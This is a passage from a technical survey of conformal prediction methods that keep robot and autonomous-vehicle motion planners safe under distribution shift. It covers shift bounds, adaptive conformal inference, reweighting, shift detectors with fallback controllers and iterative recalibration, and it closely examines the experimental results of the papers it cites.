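The least accurate predictor had the highest coverage with the direct method. Its errors were more spread out, so its bounds were the loosest and often fell far below the drone's true safety margin. A monitor that uses such bounds raises many needless alarms.

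These figures come from one run with 100 test trajectories, so chance alone can move coverage by 9 percentage points either way. The CNN's 0.69 is consistent with the 70% target, and the gap between the CNN and the LSTM may be due to chance. The 18-point gap between the CNN and the transformer is harder to explain by chance, but it isn't evidence against transformers in general, especially if this one was trained on the same 200 trajectories as the LSTM.

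No other comparison in this line of work comes closer to testing whether the choice of predictor matters inside a verifier, but this one includes neither ARIMA models nor SVMs.

### Choosing the shift bound before deployment

Both studies estimated ε from test data, which a designer doesn't have before deployment. A designer who did have 500 trajectories from the new conditions would have little reason to use the method, because calibrating ordinary conformal prediction on them would give an 80% guarantee without any shift bound. In principle, four trajectories would be enough for a finite radius at that level.

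Zhao and colleagues say they estimated ε only to validate their algorithms. That is fair, since a test of the theorem has to satisfy the theorem's assumption. The experiments therefore show what happens when the engineer has the right ε, but not that anyone can find it.

Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate plausible shifts, but they call it "still heuristic". *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), by Long, Zhao and colleagues, still assumes a known limit on the shift.

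When engineers measure the shift in the prediction errors, its bound ε also depends on the predictor. The old value of ε no longer applies if they replace an LSTM with an ARIMA model, retrain the LSTM, or change the rule that the monitor checks.

In both papers, Zhao and colleagues reply that ε can serve as a tuning parameter, as in robust control, where engineers design a controller to work for a range of possible errors in their model of the machine without knowing the actual error. The comparison is only partly reasonable, because a range in robust control often has a physical meaning, such as a load of between 0 and 5 kilograms, which can be checked with a scale. Nobody can tell by looking at a street whether ε is 0.05 or 0.15. In these experiments, a centimetre of box position and a 2% change in speed gave values of ε that differed by a factor of up to three.

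The engineer can avoid this problem by reporting ε as the amount of shift the chosen radius tolerates, rather than claiming 95% coverage under an assumed shift. A radius that covers 99% of cases in calibration conditions keeps coverage above 95% for any shift in the errors below 0.04. This conditional statement is true whatever happens on the road, but it doesn't establish that the shift will stay below 0.04.

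A shift caused by the planner itself is easier to handle, because engineers decide how much to change the planner. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially* (2025) adds an allowance for the effect of each planner update on the surrounding agents. In a test with a car and a pedestrian, the version without this allowance fell below its target coverage in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius had settled. The versions with the allowance maintained the target coverage, and their regions still shrank over time.

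### Adding metres to the radius

A shift bound can also limit how far errors move, instead of how many cases change. Suppose the engineer assumes that every calibration error could grow by at most r metres. Then the new radius is

C + r,

because every error that was within C is now within C + r. The corresponding distance between the two error distributions is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the smallest r for which one distribution can become the other without moving any error by more than r. This kind of region is finite as long as r and the ordinary radius are.

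Long and colleagues compare the two corrections. Raising the quantile level hardly changes the radius where calibration errors lie close together, but it can overshoot where they are sparse. In the previous section's example, the two largest errors among the nine calibration cars were 1.4 and 10 metres, and the radius for an 80% target was 1.4 metres. A shift bound of ε = 0.1 moves the radius from the eighth-smallest error to the ninth, or 10 metres. Adding an allowance of r = 1 metre to the original radius would give 2.4 metres.

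The right radius r depends on the shift. A radius of 2.4 metres may be enough if rain makes every forecast a little worse, but if more cars brake, r would have to be about 10 metres, because their errors jump from almost nothing to 10 metres. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a combined measure that lets a small share of errors move any distance and all the others move by at most a fixed amount. It raises the quantile level and then adds metres, and the engineer has to choose two limits instead of one.

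### Learning from generated environments

Rahaman and colleagues try to make the shift smaller before allowing for it. They assume that the surroundings change with something the robot can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect prediction errors under several values of this quantity and train a diffusion model on them. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new data by gradually removing noise, and this one takes the observed quantity as an input.
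2. During operation, measure the quantity and generate synthetic calibration errors for its current value.
3. Compute the conformal radius from the synthetic errors.
4. Enlarge the radius to allow for the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones.

The allowance in the last step only has to cover the generator's faults, rather than the whole difference between the old and new conditions. The diffusion model could also generate complete trajectories, but generating only the errors is faster.

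Rahaman and colleagues ran the test in the ORCA simulator, with a robot vehicle and two other moving agents in a two-lane corridor. They made ten environments by shifting the other agents' destinations sideways in steps of 3 centimetres and making the agents slightly faster. They trained the diffusion model on every second environment and tested on all ten, with a target coverage of 90%. The observed quantity was the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

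| Calibration errors | Allowance for shift | Result without replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from one fixed environment | None | Frequent safety violations |
| Synthetic, for the current environment | None | Some safety violations |
| Synthetic, for the current environment | Estimated from test data | Near-perfect safety, coverage on target |
| Synthetic, for the current environment | Calculated from the generator's own error | Near-perfect safety, coverage on target |

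Replanning at every step reduced the robot's collisions even where coverage was poor, because the robot could correct its path as the others moved. The second row shows that synthetic data close to the real conditions was not enough by itself.

Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the remaining shift without prior knowledge. Estimating it directly requires some trajectories from the new conditions, and calculating it from the generator's error requires held-out errors from those conditions. If the robot meets a value it has no data for, they propose pooling data from the nearest known values. This is sensible when conditions change smoothly, as they did in this test. Four of the five unseen environments lay between two that the model had trained on, and the fifth was one step outside the training range.

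The synthetic data also slows planning, from 42 milliseconds per step to as much as half a second with the 500 to 1,000 samples that the 90% target needed in practice. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, for which they set an upper limit of 1 second. But the simulated robot moves in steps of 0.125 seconds, so a real one would have to replan less often or generate the errors in advance.

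The approach also depends on observing the right quantity. At the new stop sign, traffic density and visibility are unchanged. A generator that takes them as inputs would produce the same errors as before, and the allowance for its faults would be too small because it was estimated on the old data.

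## Updating, detecting and falling back during operation

A robot can soon check its forecasts by observing how the cars and people around it move. It can use the results to resize its prediction regions or switch to a more cautious controller. Both responses depend on first detecting the shift, which may happen too late to help in the encounter that reveals it.

### Adaptive conformal inference

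Ordinary conformal prediction uses the same failure probability δ for every forecast. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust it after each one. If δₜ is the working value at step t, their rule is

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the true position fell outside the region (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). The engineer chooses the step size γ. A miss lowers the working value, which widens the next region, and a hit raises it a little, which narrows the next region.

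With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working value by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Suppose past errors follow the normal distribution from the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and errors on the road suddenly grow.

| Step | Working value δₜ | Radius | Error | Result | Next working value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 4.9 m | 6 m | Miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 5.8 m | 7 m | Miss | 0.010 |
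| 3 | 0.010 | 7.7 m | 6.5 m | Hit | 0.015 |

The radius for the fourth step is 7.3 metres. For simplicity, the example leaves the new errors out of the list of past errors. Undoing one miss takes nine hits, so the working value settles only when about one forecast in ten misses, whatever the cause.

#### Why coverage holds in the long run

The proof requires no assumptions about the data. By convention, the region includes every position when δₜ is below 0 and none when δₜ is above 1. If δₜ falls below 0, the next forecast can't miss, so δₜ rises again. Each step changes δₜ by at most γ, so it never falls below −γ and, by the same reasoning, never rises above 1 + γ.

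Adding up the updates over T steps with M misses gives

final working value = δ₁ + γ(T · δ − M).

The left-hand side is at least −γ, which rearranges to

M ≤ T · δ + (δ₁ + γ)/γ.

In the example, the last term is 3, so there can be at most 103 misses over 1,000 forecasts, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses every position. The upper limit on the working value also guarantees at least 81 misses, so the regions can't stay too wide forever.

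#### No promise at the moment of the shift

The guarantee applies to the long-run share of misses. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, point out that such methods give up the guarantee at each time step. Suppose every encounter with a braking driver produces 20 forecasts, and the region misses the first two and covers the other 18. The miss rate is the intended 10%, but both misses come just as the driver starts to brake.

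Useless regions can still achieve the target long-run coverage. A method that outputs the whole road nine times out of ten and an empty region the tenth has 90% coverage. Gibbs and Candès warn of a milder version, in which a large step size makes the regions swing between too wide and too narrow. A small step size makes them adapt slowly. At the step size used in their experiments, γ = 0.005, it would take 23 misses in a row to push the working value from 0.1 to below zero, which is more than 11 seconds at two forecasts a second.

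Their experiments included forecasts of stock market volatility. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction strayed far from its 90% target on some stocks, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close on all 12 stocks they examined. They measured coverage over windows of about two years, so a week of misses would barely change the result. This makes it a weak test for a robot that may have a second to react, although it is sensible for a long series of prices.

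### Planning among moving agents

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses adaptive regions in a model predictive controller. A robot can't immediately check a forecast made several steps ahead, so at each step it compares an agent's current position with the forecasts it made for that moment one step ago, two steps ago and so on. It updates a separate working value for each number of steps ahead.

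This delays the update most for the longest forecasts. In the three-car example, the constant-velocity forecast for the braking car is 1 metre wrong after half a second, and the robot can adjust its one-step region then. It can measure the 10-metre error in the 2-second forecast only after 2 seconds, when the car has already reached 30 metres. The safety theorem of Dixit and colleagues uses only the one-step regions and bounds the average probability of a violation over the run, provided the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step.

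Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to dodge a flying frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each value of δ. The drone replanned 20 times a second and looked half a second ahead. They ran ten step sizes in parallel, from 0.0008 to 0.13, and gave more weight to those that had recently worked well. The table shows the results for δ = 0.025.

| How the drone sized its regions | Planner found a plan | Avoided the frisbee, if it had a plan | Average closest distance |
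|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| Bootstrap estimate of the variance | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Extended Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that their drone avoided the frisbee without keeping as far away as the others. But it both had a plan and avoided the frisbee in only about 83% of all throws, compared with 97% for the Kalman filter. With δ = 0.05, the planner found a plan even less often, in 80.9% of throws. They attribute this to sudden jumps in region size when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

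The frisbee also doesn't react to the drone, so the test doesn't show how well the regions would work for a pedestrian who stops because a robot came too close. It does show that they can adapt to a poor motion model, in this case a linear forecast of a nonlinear flight. Other researchers have since used adaptive regions in different planners. For example, *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses them to construct "shields" that block unsafe actions.

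### Reweighting the calibration data

Reweighting can correct the radius before the robot observes any errors in the new conditions, but it works only for covariate shift. It gives more weight to calibration trajectories whose histories have become more common and less to those whose histories have become rarer:

w(h) = (density of history h in use) / (density of history h in calibration).

The radius is the smallest calibration error such that the errors no larger than it carry at least a fraction 1 − δ of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new trajectory, whose error is treated as infinite. Gibbs and Candès credit Tibshirani and colleagues with showing that this gives valid regions.

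Suppose 80 of 100 calibration cars were in a city, with errors below 1 metre, and 20 were on a motorway, with errors of 1.2, 1.4 and so on up to 5 metres. In use, 80% of cars are on the motorway, so city trajectories get a weight of 0.25 and motorway trajectories a weight of 4. For a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction gives a radius of 3.2 metres, which would cover only about 64% of cars in the new mix. Reweighting gives a radius of 4.8 metres for a new car on the motorway. However, reweighting reduces the effective sample size, because the radius now depends mainly on the 20 motorway trajectories. By a standard formula, the 100 weighted trajectories carry about as much information as 31 unweighted ones.

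The calculation was easy because there were only two kinds of history, and the engineer knew how common each one was. Gibbs and Candès note that the method needs the density ratio to be known or very accurately estimated. A real history in Argoverse 2 has 50 positions, or 100 coordinates, so its density is a product of 100 factors, one for each coordinate given the earlier ones. If the estimated ratio is 5% too high in every factor for one history and correct for another, the first gets about 130 times too much weight relative to the second.

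An engineer can avoid estimating the two densities separately by training a classifier to distinguish old histories from new ones and converting its output into their ratio. But if the classifier separates them almost perfectly, the weights become extreme. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) addresses this problem by regularising the ratio for data with many dimensions.

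No estimate helps if the new histories never occurred in calibration. When every car moves 10 metres per step instead of 4 to 6, all the calibration trajectories have zero weight and the radius is infinite. At the new stop sign, however, the histories are as common as before, so every weight is 1 and the radius stays the same, although most cars now brake.

### Detecting a shift and falling back

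A robot can stop relying on its predictor when conditions look unfamiliar, instead of correcting the regions. This requires a detector and a fallback controller that doesn't use the predictor's forecasts.

#### Networks that disagree

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, train ten small networks to forecast a pedestrian's next position. The networks tend to agree on familiar motion and disagree on unfamiliar motion, so a wide spread in their forecasts triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold. If the threshold is the 97th smallest spread among 100 calibration points, about 4% of normal points should trigger an alarm.

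Without an alarm, the car plans around the networks' average forecast. During an alarm, it avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at a top speed of 4.5 metres per second. This fallback does not depend on training data, but it is very cautious. After 2 seconds, the area to avoid extends 9 metres from the pedestrian's starting position, and the simulated road was only 7.2 metres wide.

Contreras and colleagues tested the system on recordings of ten pedestrians crossing the road normally, and on altered versions in which the pedestrian ran at the car after 1.3 seconds. They also tested the detector without the rest of the system, using Trajectron++, a much larger predictor, on the nuScenes driving data.

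| Predictor | What counts as one case | False alarms | Missed shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small networks | One check | 12 of 270 (4.4%) | 20 of 230 (8.7%) |
| Trajectron++ | One whole trajectory | 869 of 6,230 (13.9%) | 19 of 230 (8.3%) |

The 20 missed checks were the first two after the pedestrian changed direction in each of ten simulations. The car checked about five times a second, so it kept using the wrong forecast for roughly half a second. At its starting speed of 10 metres per second, it would travel about 5 metres in that time.

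The false-alarm rate is higher for Trajectron++ because one alarm anywhere in a trajectory counts. Four independent checks, each with a 4% false-alarm rate, would give a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. Conformal calibration limits false alarms at a single check, but it can't limit missed shifts, because the calibration data contain no shifted cases.

The car didn't hit the pedestrian in any run. For comparison, Contreras and colleagues ran the conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues. It collided with pedestrians who ran at the car, because its radius still reflected normal walking. When pedestrians behaved normally, both systems got past them in 60% of runs, while a version that always used the fallback consistently failed to reach its goal. However, there were only ten attacks, and even a system that collided in a quarter of such attacks would have about a 6% chance of avoiding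 all ten.

#### Switching on the size of the region

A robot can also base the switch on an adaptive conformal bound. Huang and colleagues trained one driving policy to avoid collisions and another to both avoid collisions and drive fast. Their predictor forecasts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps ahead. The car uses the cautious policy whenever this forecast plus its error bound exceeds a threshold. They trained the system at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, then allowed higher speeds in a simulated highway test. The table gives the average time in seconds before a collision or the end of the 40-second run.

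| Policy | 20 to 30 m/s | 20 to 40 m/s | 20 to 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy only | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| Learned policy that receives the error bound as an input | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Switching | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |

Some of this improvement comes from driving more slowly. When speeds of up to 40 metres per second were allowed, the switching car averaged 24 and the fast policy 35. But at equal collision rates, the switching car was faster than versions that used other measures of uncertainty or none. Giving the error bound to a learned policy worked less well than a fixed switching rule, apparently because the policy had not learned how to respond to a large bound at unfamiliar speeds.

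The theory behind the switch assumes that using the cautious policy for long enough will bring the error rate below its target. This is plausible if slowing down makes other cars easier to predict. In this simulator, the car could not go below 20 metres per second under any policy, so it could never stop as a last resort.

#### Gradients from the observed past

In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) detect shifts without changing the original predictor. Their method splits the observed history in half and trains an additional decoder to forecast the second half from the first. The robot has already observed the second half, so it can compute the forecasting loss immediately.

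The warning signal is the length of the gradient of this loss with respect to the input of the decoder's last layer. It measures how much a small change in the network's internal summary of the scene would change the loss. The loss itself was almost useless as a signal, perhaps because some familiar scenes are also hard to forecast.

De Vita and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 50% is no better than guessing.

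| Test | Gradient method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| New cities and weather (Shifts dataset) | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Right turns absent from training (Argoverse) | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Left turns absent from training (Argoverse) | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| High speeds absent from training (Argoverse) | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| One second before a collision at a simulated intersection | 96.1% | 67.9% |

The alternatives on Argoverse included a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the normal data. It scored between 52.8% and 61.6%.

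The paper gives no false-alarm or missed-shift rates. As a rough guide, if the scores of normal and shifted scenes followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 71% would mean that a threshold allowing 5% false alarms misses about 80% of shifted scenes. The method beats the alternatives, but it is too weak on its own to decide when a car should brake. On Argoverse, the shifted scenes often had lower scores than the normal ones, so an alarm triggered by high scores would have failed. De Vita and colleagues attribute the lower scores to unstable training.

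The result at the intersection is much stronger, but the task was easier because the training data contained only collision-free episodes, and by one second before a crash the vehicles' motion may already look quite different. The score takes only 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute, so it could still be useful as one warning signal among several.

### Why a history can't reveal concept shift in advance

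Pure concept shift changes what follows a given history but not how common each history is, so a detector that receives only histories raises alarms at the same rate before and after the shift. For example, if a council puts up a stop sign, a detector with a 4% false-alarm rate would flag 4% of cars both before and after the change, and would miss the other 96% afterwards.

The shift becomes visible when drivers start to brake, because their histories then include the braking. Contreras and colleagues describe the pedestrian who runs at the car as covariate shift, which is accurate once the running is part of the input. At the moment the pedestrian turns, though, the input is still an ordinary walk, and only what follows is unusual. This may explain why the first two checks always failed.

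Checking past forecasts works better at the stop sign. In the earlier example, the region around the constant-velocity forecast misses 5% of cars before the sign goes up and 90% afterwards. If drivers act independently, three misses in a row have a probability of 1 in 8,000 under the old conditions and 73% under the new ones. A monitor could detect the change after a few cars, but the robot would already have driven near those cars using the wrong forecasts.

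### When the robot causes the shift

A new planner can make old calibration data invalid even if nothing else on the street changes. Suppose an engineer measures forecast errors while a robot drives close to other vehicles, then adds a wide safety margin based on those errors. The robot keeps its distance, the other drivers swerve less, and the margin becomes wider than the new errors require. If the engineer reduces the margin, the drivers may start swerving again.

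Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift and handle it by recalibrating in rounds:

1. Run the robot with its current margins, starting with none, and record 250 encounters.
2. Find the largest forecast error in each encounter for each number of steps ahead, and compute a conformal radius from these errors.
3. Move the margins 80% to 90% of the way from their old values to the new radii.
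4. Repeat until the margins almost stop changing.

The margins settle if each change causes a smaller one in the next round. For example, if changing the margin by 1 metre alters the other drivers' behaviour enough to change the next radius by half a metre, the following changes are at most 25 centimetres, 12.5 centimetres and so on. Binny and Dixit prove convergence under this kind of condition, but they support the condition with general arguments instead of measurements. The condition could fail if a slightly wider margin makes a car pass behind another instead of in front, since a small change would then have a large effect.

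In their first test, two simulated vehicles each forecast the other's path with an LSTM, but only one used safety margins. The regions were allowed to miss 15% of positions, and a run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Round | Collisions | Positions outside the region | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin) | 42.5% | – | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 92.0% |
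| 2 | 6.5% | 16.6% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12.3% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |

The first margins were far too wide because they came from encounters in which neither vehicle left any margin. The next margins were slightly too narrow. Engineers would normally stop after the first calibration, which gives a vehicle that is safe but overly cautious and sometimes gets stuck.

In the second test, all three vehicles used margins and the allowed miss rate was 10%. The table compares the final results from 200 test runs of each kind.

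| Method | Success, two vehicles | Collisions, two vehicles | Success, three vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Positions outside the region, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57.0% | 43.0% | 24.5% | 35.2% | – |
| One calibration | 90.5% | 0% | 88.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% |
| Repeated calibration | 96.5% | 0.5% | 87.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 97.0% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% |

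A single calibration was too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so a fixed adjustment can't correct both. Binny and Dixit report an improvement of "up to 9.6%", which is the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0%, or 8.5 percentage points. That gain required retraining the LSTM in every round. Without retraining, the margins for three vehicles began to change again after the fourth round, and they conclude that the process was unstable.

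The method also needs somewhere safe to collect its data. In the first round with two vehicles, more than 40% of runs ended in a collision, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The resulting margins suit simulated drivers, and real drivers may react differently. Engineers could start on a real road with wide margins and reduce them gradually, but Binny and Dixit did not test this. Their guarantee applies once the margins have settled. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* adds an allowance for the effect of each update and aims to maintain coverage during the earlier rounds too.

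The table compares what each method assumes and guarantees, and how soon it can react.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | When it reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | The robot observes the true positions soon after each forecast | A long-run miss rate close to δ | After misses, with a longer delay for longer forecasts |
| Reweighting | Covariate shift only, and an accurate density ratio | Average coverage of at least 1 − δ | Before any errors, once the engineer can estimate the ratio |
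| Ensemble detector with fallback (Contreras and colleagues) | Normal cases resemble the calibration data, and pedestrians have a known top speed | A limit on false alarms at each check, but none on missed shifts | When the networks disagree, about half a second late in the simulations |
| Switching on an adaptive error bound (Huang and colleagues) | The cautious policy eventually reduces errors | A limit on the long-run miss rate | When the forecast plus its error bound crosses a threshold |
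| Gradient-based detector (De Vita and colleagues) | The shift shows in the observed history | None | After unusual motion enters the history |
| Repeated calibration (Binny and Dixit) | Each change in the margins causes a smaller one in the next round | Coverage of at least 1 − δ once the margins settle | Between rounds of data collection |
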